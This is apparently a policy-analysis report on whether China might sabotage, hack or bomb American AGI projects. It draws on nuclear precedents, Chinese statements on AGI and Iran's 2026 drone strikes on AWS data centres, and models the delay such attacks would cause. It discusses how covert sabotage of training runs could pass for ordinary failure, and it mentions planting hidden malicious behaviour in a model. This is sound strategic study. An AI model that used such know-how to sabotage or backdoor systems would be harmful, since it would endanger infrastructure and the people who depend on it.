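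Later events fit the sceptics' account but don't prove it. By 1991 Iraq was enriching uranium, which needs no reactor, and some of its nuclear sites escaped American bombing because the United States didn't know they existed. But Iraq might have tried enrichment even if Osirak had survived, and with both the uranium and plutonium routes open it might have had a bomb sooner. The raid temporarily closed off the plutonium route. It is much less clear that it delayed an Iraqi bomb, and it certainly didn't end Iraq's interest in one.

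Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the standard example of sabotage without bombs. Its target was Iran's Natanz plant, where centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. Stuxnet infected the centrifuges' controllers and changed their speed until they broke, while operators saw normal readings. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it. Outside analysts think about 1,000 centrifuges failed. Iran replaced them and went on enriching, and estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to a year or two. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, which supports the earlier assumption that covert sabotage has few consequences for the attacker. However, the software also spread far beyond Natanz, and its discovery ended the secrecy it depended on.

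The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 were much heavier. Israel bombed nuclear sites over twelve days in June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. In the following weeks, the American Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a leaked preliminary assessment that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon said one to two years. Nobody has been able to settle the question because Iran has since kept international inspectors out of the bombed sites.

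Those inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent typical of weapons. According to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), the agency's head thought this was enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. On 27 February 2026 the agency still could not say how much of the uranium remained or where it was. A new war began the next day, with more strikes on nuclear sites.

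On 13 November 2026, the IAEA reported that it still could not rule out diversion of the uranium (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). This is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb. The 2025 campaign had destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but little is known about another plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due the next day, but the bombing began first. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear*, reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in tunnels under the city.

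The attackers did great damage to buildings and machines but lost track of the material that mattered most. The simpler test leaves out this drawback. An attack can lower the rival's chance of success while making the attacker much less certain what that chance is, and an uncertain attacker may feel that it has to strike again.

### Targets that already had nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their enemies bombed them. States that did have them have mostly avoided such attacks. Some Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but the United States never launched one. Moscow threatened China in 1969 but did not carry out the threat. Libya wanted to hit Israel's Dimona nuclear plant after the Osirak raid but found no partner. The only such attack on a nuclear-armed state in Fuhrmann's survey came during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq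 fired Scud missiles at Dimona and missed by a wide margin.

Nuclear weapons only partly explain why some states escaped attack. China in 1964, Pakistan in the 1980s and North Korea in 1994 probably had no usable bomb, and they weren't attacked either. William Perry, the US defence secretary in 1994, later said that Washington had been prepared to risk war with North Korea, but a deal came first. An attacker also has less to gain once a rival has the bomb, because an attack can no longer stop the rival from getting one. The attacker's expected losses rise at about the same time, so the nuclear record can't show which of the two changes prevented an attack.

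With AI the two would come apart. The United States has a large nuclear arsenal and nobody has built an AGI that would give it lasting dominance, so China would face the full cost of attacking a nuclear power while still having everything to gain from prevention. There is hardly any precedent for that. The nearest in these sources is from 1965, when American naval intelligence thought that China, by then a nuclear power, would soon have submarines able to launch missiles at the United States. Paul Nitze, the secretary of the navy, and other navy officials proposed sinking the first one on its maiden voyage. The United States did not act on the idea, and Burr and Richelson note that China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s. One proposal that came to nothing is very thin evidence about what China would do now. ("What an attacker would risk" considers how far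 nuclear deterrence between the two countries would hold.)

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

American AI projects belong to companies, but the nuclear record gives little reason to think that commercial ownership would protect them. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's Bushehr power station in the 1980s, although it was meant to generate electricity. Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf support the same conclusion. Commercial ownership matters more because it makes a project's purpose harder to see. Companies build data centres to sell services as well as to train new models, so a rival can't infer a bid for dominance from the construction as easily as it could interpret a hidden reactor in the Syrian desert.

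A programme is also harder to stop by bombing when it is spread over several sites. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq and Syria each had one facility whose loss would set back the whole programme, whereas an attacker would have had to hit several in Iran. American AI development is spread over several companies and many data centres, so it resembles Iran's programme more than Syria's. It may be harder still to stop, because a trained model, unlike uranium, can be copied to another building.

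Iraq, Syria and Iran had all signed the treaty that forbids them to build nuclear weapons, which gave their attackers a partial legal excuse. Robert Johnson thought in 1964 that world opinion might accept force against China if China were openly violating an international arms control agreement. No treaty forbids building AGI, so China would not have this excuse for attacking an American project.

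In most of these cases, the state considering an attack was also the stronger side. The United States in 1964 and the Soviet Union in 1969 could have done far more harm to China than China could have done to them, and they still held back. If China attacked American AI, it would be the weaker side, facing the most powerful military in the world.

An attack on AI could, however, be more attractive than the nuclear record suggests, because a shorter delay might be enough to justify it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Israel already had the bomb when they considered or carried out these attacks, so they were trying to stop a rival from getting it and needed the delay to last. In 1964, a delay of four or five years did not seem worth a war to Washington. China is itself in the AI race, so it might find a much shorter delay worthwhile if it were close behind the leader.

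## How Beijing reads the American push for AGI

China's leaders would want to delay an American AGI project only if they saw a bid for dominance, believed that AGI would be decisive and expected to lose the race for good. American plans are mostly public, so it is fairly easy to tell what China's leaders can see. Their beliefs are much harder to determine, because Xi Jinping and the few people around him do not explain their thinking on AGI, and outsiders have to infer it from speeches, plans and budgets.

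### What China can see

| Date | Signal | Who is behind it | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China | Biden administration | Keeping the technology from China's military |
| November 2024 | Proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme | A commission that advises Congress | Reaching AGI first |
| January 2025 | Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, at a White House event | Computing power for OpenAI |
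| July 2025 | AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race" | Trump administration | American dominance in AI generally |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | Department of Energy | Faster scientific research |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | President Trump and six technology companies | Internal controls and outside auditors |

Only the commission's proposal fits the definition of a bid for AGI dominance. The commission has no power to carry it out, but it did ask Congress for multiyear contracts with AI and data centre companies and for the Pentagon's highest priority rating on supplies.

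The AI Action Plan begins by saying the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and Chinese officials will have noticed the phrase. But its policies cover things like faster permits for data centres and exports of American AI, and none sets out to build AGI. Trump's order for the Genesis Mission compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the work is to train AI on the government's scientific data and use it for research.

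Official American language became more alarming in the autumn of 2026. The Associated Press reported in September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, whom Gizmodo identifies as the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". A Chinese analyst would notice that the president now talks about superintelligence and has given the subject to the man who oversees the spy agencies, even though the accord Trump signed with the companies just before the appointment is voluntary and concerns safety rather than domination.

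The chip controls are probably better evidence of American intentions than American rhetoric about AGI, because they cost American companies sales and directly hold China back. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) says the Biden administration reportedly imposed the controls partly to secure an AGI lead over China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea that AGI would bring a decisive advantage spread through American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin finds that Washington's current strategy reflects the same belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage, and thinks this belief deserves closer examination.

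Most of the money behind the American push, however, comes from companies. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). Tom's Hardware later put the figure at about $725 billion, based on plans the companies announced after the first quarter. Some of these companies say openly that they want AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* cites a projection that American spending on AI computing infrastructure will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029.

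They also say that America must reach AGI before China. The Wire China points out that they use this warning to ask for more power infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data. An American official can discount the warning as lobbying, but a Chinese official might not, especially when members of the US government repeat it.

All this falls short of a bid for AGI dominance. The American government wants to dominate AI and several American companies want AGI, but no state programme yet joins the two aims. That distinction may be clearer in Washington than in Beijing. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar of AI governance, writes in China-US Focus that Stargate was the cornerstone of a January 2025 presidential order on AI infrastructure. President Biden signed that order a week before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, which they did after Trump had taken office.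 Lu also counts Trump's 2019 order on AI as part of a strategy for leadership in AGI, although few people in Washington were discussing AGI at the time. If a specialist can confuse public policy with private investment, generals and Politburo members may do so too. Their own state directs its leading companies, and they might well assume that Washington does the same.

### Whether Chinese leaders think AGI would be decisive

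In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS considers four interpretations of China's AGI effort and sees the Chinese approach as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it doesn't guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will.

Other specialists disagree more sharply. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal. They want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and the national programmes are designed to do that. In his account, China is running several races at once, including races to make models cheaper, get people to use them and put them into robots and cars. He describes one Chinese effort as "Manhattan Project-like", but its purpose is to make China self-sufficient in semiconductors.

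AEI's *China's AI Strategy*, from May 2025, asks why Xi would put up with an American lead if he believed what American laboratories say about AGI, and answers that Beijing cares more about adoption. When the Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, the official headline called for an "application-oriented approach". This is decent evidence, but American export controls could also explain China's calm. They kept the best chips out of reach, so China could not have run an all-out race for AGI even if Xi had wanted one.

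The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues instead that Beijing pursues breakthroughs and broad use together, and that people who focus only on the talk of applications miss half the policy. The city of Beijing helped found an institute for general AI in 2020 and issued measures to promote the field in 2023. Other provinces held competitions and offered subsidies.

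Some of this disagreement arises because the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI. The Jamestown Foundation treats the Beijing city government's 2023 measures as the first systematic local policy to make AGI an achievable goal. Chan, in his newsletter High Capacity, finds that the same document hardly differs from ordinary AI policy, since it supports computing power, data and applications without suggesting that society will be transformed.

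A second translation matters even more. The Jamestown article quotes Xi as telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, but nothing in the Chinese phrase, 占领先机、赢得优势, means "decisive". The article's other translation, "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage", is closer. Xi was urging his colleagues to get ahead, as he might in any important industry, so the quotation isn't evidence that he expects AGI to settle the rivalry.

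The sceptics' reading has become harder to defend since March 2026, when China adopted its Five-Year Plan for the period to 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that this was the first such plan since ChatGPT-style AI became popular. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, quotes its instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The plan lists general-purpose models separately, so the term can no longer be read as another name for them. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not converted. The plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and "explore" is milder wording than one would expect if Beijing believed AGI would decide which country dominates the world.

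Xi's own statements fit that description. udn's *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程* reports that AI is the only frontier technology to which the Politburo has devoted two study sessions. At the 2018 session, Xi called it a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition. In January 2026 he spoke of an "epoch-making technological transformation", but in the same speech, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*, he warned provincial governments against reckless spending. He would probably worry less about idle data centres if he thought that the first country to reach AGI would rule the others.

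At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi ranked AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet (Xi 2026, *Full text*, Xinhua transcript). Those technologies changed the balance of power between countries, but none gave its inventor permanent control over everyone else. According to The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan*, he also warned that concentrating computing power and expertise could create a new kind of historical inequality, which is closer to a fear of dominance. But he was speaking to foreign guests, many from poorer countries, and presenting China as the generous alternative to the United States, so the speech is better evidence of Chinese diplomacy than of private fears.

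Chinese military writers take AI very seriously, but they usually mean its use in warfare rather than AGI. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", meaning war in which AI is built into sensors, weapons and command. The American analyst Elsa Kania, in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), described Chinese officers who expected machines to make combat decisions faster than people could follow. The first army to fight this way would have a real advantage, but it would develop the ability by putting many separate systems into service over several years, which would give a rival some time to respond.

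Scholars who write for American readers tend to stress common interests, and those who hope to encourage talks have little reason to dwell on how frightening AGI would be. Before a visit by Trump, Xiao, Sun and colleagues produced a collection at Tsinghua University on AI and US-China relations, and three of its five essays have "cooperation" in the title.

### A different idea of what AGI is

Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world. Zhang Peng, the head of the AI company Z.ai, described to an interviewer a system that predicts what will happen, acts through a robot body and learns from the result. Qian finds versions of this idea among company founders, university researchers and state laboratories. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that China supports AI-equipped robots and drones partly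 for commercial reasons and partly as a path to AGI. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, likewise thinks of AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world.

People who hold this view have less reason to fear American data centres, because AGI would take longer to arrive and would depend on factories and robots as well as chips, and China makes more robots than any other country. The most influential Chinese view is less dramatic still and, according to American Affairs, treats AI as a general-purpose technology, much like electricity.

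The robot theory warrants some caution because Chinese companies are short of computing power and so have an incentive to favour a theory in which it isn't decisive. Qian thinks this shortage, the government's interest in applications and sincere scientific belief have probably shaped one another. The theory could also be wrong. If AI that improves its own software works as American laboratories hope, Chinese leaders might recognise the danger late and suddenly, when the American lead is already growing and they have little time to check whether their fears are justified.

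Chinese laboratories say they already use AI to help develop AI. In February 2026 the company MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed that AI generated 80 per cent of its newly committed code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai claimed that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement, the American term for AI that makes better AI. Qian concludes that Western analysts look for terms that Chinese researchers have no reason to use. Analysts in Beijing could just as easily make the opposite mistake. American executives constantly talk about AGI to investors as well as governments, and an analyst who took every statement literally would conclude that the race was nearly over.

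Public evidence suggests that Chinese leaders consider AI extremely important and have begun to take an interest in AGI. The argument that China might attack preventively requires a stronger belief, that an American AGI could defeat or coerce China even while China still had its nuclear weapons. Chinese speeches and plans don't express this belief, though a government that held it might keep quiet. But China's budgets, which are harder to fake than speeches, also suggest that its leaders don't hold it.

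### The reaction to American talk of strikes

In August 2026, CNAS suggested that Washington rehearse how it might stop China from reaching AGI, and Chinese media criticized its list of options, which ended with missiles. The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper group, called the report "highly inflammatory". Its editorial compared talk of using force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and said that China would "not let this fantasy succeed". The web portal china.com called the proposal extremely reckless in the headline of *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026).

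The editorial makes the report sound more favorable to war than it is. Even TechRadar's unsympathetic article, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, quotes the lead author, Jacob Stokes, calling kinetic attacks the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate. He preferred to consider sabotage and hacking first.

The editorial is weak evidence of Chinese policy, because the *Global Times* is often more belligerent than the government and its English editorials are written for foreigners. The editorial contains no claim that AGI would be decisive and no threat to attack American data centres. If anything, it commits the newspaper to the principle that data centres, chip plants and power grids are civilian and off limits. That principle would be awkward to abandon if China wanted to attack such sites in America, though states abandon such principles easily enough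 when they are frightened.

The episode shows more clearly how news of the American debate reaches China. Within about a week, Chinese readers were seeing a think tank's recommendation to study an option presented as an American proposal to bomb their country. The *Global Times* emphasized that Stokes used to work in the White House and warned that he might bring his ideas back into government. Chinese officials who read the 2024 proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project could infer the same about the commission that wrote it.

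### Whether China would expect to lose its power

Oscar Delaney of IAPS has described more precisely than most writers what Beijing would have to believe to launch a preventive attack. His premise is that China will expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar. By this he means that the Communist Party would fall, or that China would cease to be a great power.

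He gives several reasons to accept the premise. AI that automated AI research could turn a small lead into a large one, and the leader could then interfere with rival projects while building up its industry and armed forces. If the Americans lost control of their superintelligence, China would fare no better. China also has capable spies and strong reasons to use them, so its beliefs about the American project should be roughly accurate. The change would probably take months or years, slow enough for Beijing to notice but fast enough for the Americans to pull ahead. A slower change might never give the United States a decisive lead.

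The main reason to doubt the premise is China's nuclear arsenal. Even a superintelligence might be unable to find and disable every warhead before China responded, and a few dozen surviving warheads would be enough to destroy American cities. Fearon holds a similar view, which "What an attacker would risk" develops further. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, and that a sudden breakthrough might catch them by surprise. Spies can report how good a model is, but not how it will affect the balance of power, because nobody knows that.

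Delaney puts the chance that his premise holds at about 70 per cent. This is a forecast of what Chinese leaders will think, rather than what they think today, because he expects China's awareness to grow as AI improves. It is also conditional on the United States getting superintelligence while China has nothing comparable. Chinese leaders could accept the premise and still feel safe if they expected China to be close behind.

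The 70 per cent figure is defensible for superintelligence, though perhaps a little high given how little there is in the Chinese sources about nuclear weapons and AI together. It should be a good deal lower for AGI in the ordinary sense, which might make the United States much richer without giving it any way to remove the Chinese government.

### How far behind China is

Chan estimated in April 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed the American ones by "several months or more". Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, had put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap may have shrunk since then. Bloomberg described the American lead as "rapidly narrowing" in the headline of a 20 August story that the Hoover Institution circulated.

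The most recent scores still show a clear gap between American and Chinese models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its general index in late September 2026. A week earlier, SiliconANGLE had reported that the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other leading open models. The gap can't be converted directly into a lead in months, and the comparison covers only models that companies have released or let others test. Chinese intelligence would care more about models still inside the laboratories.

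China is much further behind in computing power. Chan compared Alibaba's plan to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and a working Chinese version is probably years away. If everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI, Chan said, the United States would have "the decisive advantage". He does not think it does, but a Chinese leader who came to think so would have good reason to expect defeat.

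A small gap makes an attack less attractive if China hopes to catch up, as Mueller's "fast follower" would. Delaney observes that if China could keep stealing the weights of American models (the numbers a model learns in training) well into a period of rapid progress, the United States might never gain the decisive lead that an attack would be meant to prevent. But he counters that a stolen model still needs chips to run on, and China has fewer of them.

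Chinese companies already use distillation, which is in a legal grey area between copying and stealing. A developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale, and Chan agrees that American companies should stop it. But he says distillation can improve a model only so far and doesn't explain all the Chinese progress, much of which comes from real inventions.

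A distant second has more to fear than a close second, because it may be unable to win or to copy the winner. But, as in the simpler test, a short delay is worth less to it. The size of the gap alone therefore doesn't predict whether China would attack. A close second would want cheap, deniable sabotage, while only a distant second that was frightened would have much reason to consider missiles.

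A gap of the same number of months can also come to represent much more progress. If China stays seven months behind and automated research makes American laboratories ten times faster, those seven months would bring as much progress as 70 months, or nearly six years, did before. Chinese laboratories might speed up in the same way seven months later, but until then the Americans would have a larger lead than any export control has given them. Anyone in Beijing who finds the present gap tolerable is assuming that the pace won't change this much.

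Chinese strategic tradition offers some support for patience. War on the Rocks describes Mao's three phases of a long war, in which the weaker side first survives, then builds its strength during a stalemate and finally counterattacks. A government that thinks in these terms can tolerate being behind for a long time. But the strategy depends on reaching the third phase, and patience would be China's worst choice if AGI let the United States end the contest during the stalemate.

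Chip controls, tighter laboratory security and measures against distillation are meant to protect the American lead by blocking routes by which China might catch up. They make sense if the aim is to stay ahead, since leaking models to Beijing would erode that lead. But the more completely Washington shuts China out, the less reason China has to leave the laboratories standing so that it can follow quickly behind them.

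## What sabotage, cyberattack or missiles could do to AI development

Even a frightened Chinese government would have little reason to attack if the Americans could repair the damage in a few weeks. The simpler test represents this with e, the share of the American chance of success that an attack removes. Its value depends on what the attack damages, how quickly the owners can replace it and how close behind China is. IAPS counts an attack as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months, which is a reasonable threshold because Epoch AI estimates that China lags by seven months on average.

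### From espionage to open war

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe five options for a state, which would move to more overt ones if the quieter ones failed. They think the state would probably not need missiles. The table lists the options in that order, with rough estimates of repair times based mostly on the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme and on Iran's own attacks in the Gulf.

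| Option | What it could damage | How visible it is | Likely repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Nothing directly | Invisible if it goes well | None |
| Covert sabotage | Training runs, models, chip production | Looks like bad luck | Days to months, depending on when the victim notices |
| Open cyberattack | Code, cooling, power supply | Obvious, though the attacker may deny it | Days for software, months for wrecked equipment |
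| Kinetic strike | Data centres and power plants | Obvious | Months to years |
| Wider hostilities | Many sites at once, and targets unrelated to AI | Obvious | Years |

Espionage by itself delays nobody, but an attacker can use it to learn which of many data centres matters. It can also lead to the theft of a model's weights, which Hendrycks and his co-authors place a step above espionage, with sabotage. Theft doesn't slow the Americans, but it lowers L, the loss to China if the Americans succeed, because China then has the same model, at least until the next one comes out.

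Covert sabotage may be easier to hide in AI development than it was in Iran's centrifuge halls, where a broken machine was obvious. Training runs, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, have unpredictable results even when nobody interferes, so engineers may mistake a sabotaged model for an ordinary disappointment. Once they discover the sabotage, they can recover fairly quickly, because laboratories save copies of a model throughout training and can go back to one that predates the damage. If sabotage began two weeks into a four-month run and nobody noticed until the end, the laboratory would lose more than three months of work. It would lose very little if somebody noticed the next day. The unpredictability of training also makes it hard for the saboteur to tell whether the operation worked.

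IAPS raises the possibility that China could plant hidden malicious behaviour in an American model, or simply claim to have done so. The claim alone might stop the Pentagon from trusting the model with anything important. It wouldn't delay AGI, but it might delay the military advantage that made AGI frightening.

An open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or on a nearby power plant would stop work at once. How long work stopped would depend on whether equipment broke. Engineers can restore deleted code from backups, but the waiting list for a large power transformer is often more than a year.

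Hendrycks and his co-authors say that nothing can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. China would still find it hard to fire missiles at the American mainland without appearing to start a nuclear war. According to IAPS, China doesn't seem able to launch a long-range missile strike that Washington would know was non-nuclear (see "What an attacker would risk"). IAPS also lists physical sabotage by criminals hired inside the United States, which is easier to deny than a missile strike but would probably do less damage.

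The most extreme item on the IAPS list is a nuclear explosion high above the United States. Its electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the country, which IAPS expects would set AI development back by years. China can therefore almost certainly cause a long delay if it is willing to start a nuclear war. It is much less clear how long a delay it can cause without starting one.

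### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The best evidence on physical attacks comes from the Gulf. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to the Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

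AWS said that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Its statement, in The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026), lists structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Few servers may have been affected. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* describes an internal AWS document, obtained by Business Insider, that lists 14 server racks out of action at one Dubai site and five more affected. If that is the full count, most of the disruption came from problems with the building, power and cooling.

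AWS divides each region into zones with separate power and cooling, so that the region can keep working if it loses one. The UAE region lost two of its three zones. Customers there and in Bahrain lost some or all of their rented servers, storage and databases. The ride-hailing company Careem, two payments companies, the data company Snowflake and several large banks reported disruption. The National reported that it was unclear whether AWS was to blame for the banks' problems, but Reuters later cited a person familiar with the situation who said the outages had affected some banking operations.

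AWS's recovery forecasts got worse over time. On 2 March it expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections. By 30 April it expected to need several months, and it still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In mid-September AWS said it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of the three UAE zones. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to the Reuters report in Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

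Part of the reason is that the attacks continued. Drones disrupted the Bahrain region again on 24 March, and in April it lost a second zone, which put the whole region out of service. Centrum.cz says the closure of the Strait of Hormuz also made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy electrical and cooling equipment. Repairs in a country at peace would probably go faster, though an attacker who wanted a long delay could attack again.

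Customers who moved quickly did well. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its service was fully back. Most customers in Bahrain moved their systems out before the second zone failed, but AWS could not recover data that the others had stored only in Bahrain. AWS also waived its March charges, which Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* puts at about $150 million.

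Other operators have generally kept building but changed how they do it. Oracle is adding data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia but is now reluctant to disclose all their locations, one of its executives said in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026). Customers have also begun asking about moving a national cloud to another country in an emergency. The Emirati government is reconsidering a five-gigawatt AI campus planned for a single site in Abu Dhabi. Officials now favour a network of sites around the country, some perhaps underground, with air defences, according to Reuters' sources in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found in late October that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects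 in the Gulf had generally continued, although insurance costs have risen sharply.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there. AWS declined to comment, and Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected that work. The strikes are useful evidence of what drones can do to data centres. But Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, so the strikes provide almost no evidence about whether a state would attack AI to stop a rival's rise.

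Data centres are easy to damage. They are large and sit in the open, as does their cooling and power equipment. A few drones overcame the backups AWS had designed for accidents, which rarely affect several zones at once. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told EnterpriseAM that data centres are "soft targets" and hard to protect against drones.

Halting frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models, would take much more than the attacks on the Gulf sites. Those sites rented ordinary computing to banks and apps, and no frontier training run is reported to have stopped. Anthropic, whose Claude models run partly on AWS, released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Iran was also firing at close neighbours across the Gulf, whereas China would have to reach targets across the Pacific. But training is more vulnerable to partial damage than ordinary cloud computing. A cloud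 region that loses a third of its servers can go on serving some customers with the rest, while a large training run needs its chips to work together and may stop altogether until engineers have reorganised it.

### Where the computing power is

American AI relies on some very large sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest operating in September, at about 946 megawatts. A large nuclear reactor produces about that much. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate, should be slightly larger, at one gigawatt, though only the first 200 megawatts are due this year. IAPS calls computing power "very centralized" and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy.

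Talent and ownership are less concentrated. Several American laboratories have models of similar quality and use different data centres. If an attack stopped only the leading laboratory, China would gain at most that laboratory's lead over the next American one, which may be a matter of weeks.

A national project could remove this protection by gathering the companies' chips and researchers in one place. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine the proposed Manhattan Project as a compound in the American desert, easy to see by satellite and vulnerable to attack. A bid for AGI dominance organised this way would give China both a motive to attack and a much better target. A looser bid, in which the government paid several companies to compete, would be harder to stop.

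Both countries also depend on Taiwan. According to an often-quoted estimate from the start of the decade, the island made about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, nearly all of them at TSMC, which makes the AI chips that Nvidia designs. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but far fewer than in Taiwan. American companies would suffer more than Chinese ones if Taiwan's plants were lost, because they buy the most chips. Export controls have already pushed Chinese companies towards weaker chips from mainland factories, although most of the Nvidia chips that they own or rent abroad also came from Taiwan.

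### What an attack would leave behind

The weights of a finished model are only a file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Companies that sell access to a model also keep a copy wherever they run it, so the model would survive the destruction of the data centre that trained it.

The best unreleased model may be an exception, because a laboratory worried about Chinese spies has good reason to keep very few copies of it. Data stored in only one place can be lost, as happened in Bahrain. Measures against theft can therefore make sabotage more damaging, unless the laboratory also keeps a well-guarded copy somewhere else.

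Research knowledge is even harder to destroy. Engineers who have trained a model once know which ideas failed and don't need to test them again, so a second attempt should be faster than the first. IAPS lists assassinating leading researchers among China's possible actions. That might slow a laboratory badly, but thousands of people at several companies share most of the field's knowledge.

The speed of recovery would depend mainly on spare capacity. Data centres that answer customers' questions use much the same chips as those that train models, and a company could switch some of these centres to training if it accepted the loss of revenue. It could also rent chips from competitors or use sites abroad. Careem's overnight move is a poor guide to the speed of such a recovery, because Careem needed only ordinary servers, which are plentiful. A training run that uses hundreds of thousands of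 linked chips needs another site of similar size, or several sites working together over long distances, which is technically harder.

### An estimate of the delay

A rough estimate is possible if progress in AI is proportional to the computing power available for it. The delay is then

delay = f × T

where f is the share of computing power that the attack removes and T is how long it stays missing. Losing 40 per cent for 12 months costs 0.4 × 12, or 4.8 months of progress. That falls short of the six months that IAPS requires. To reach six, the attacker would have to remove half of the computing power for a year or keep the 40 per cent out of use for 15 months.

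If China lost nothing and kept up its usual pace, a delay of 4.8 months would cut an American lead of seven months to 2.2 months. Epoch's range for the lead is four to 14 months. With a four-month lead, the delay would put China slightly ahead, and with a 14-month lead, the United States would still be more than nine months ahead.

| Assumption | Delay | American lead afterwards, starting from 7 months |
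|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent lost for 12 months | 4.8 months | 2.2 months |
| Spare chips cover half the loss from the start | 2.4 months | 4.6 months |
| Rebuilding takes 24 months | 9.6 months | None (China leads by 2.6) |
| Spare chips cover half, and rebuilding takes 24 months | 4.8 months | 2.2 months |
| New sites open on time and were due to double total computing power within the year | About 2.6 months | About 4.4 months |

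The last row matters because American companies are building so fast. The attack removes 40 per cent of the capacity that exists that day, but this loss becomes a smaller share of the total as new sites open. After a year, the Americans would be about 2.6 months behind where they would otherwise have been.

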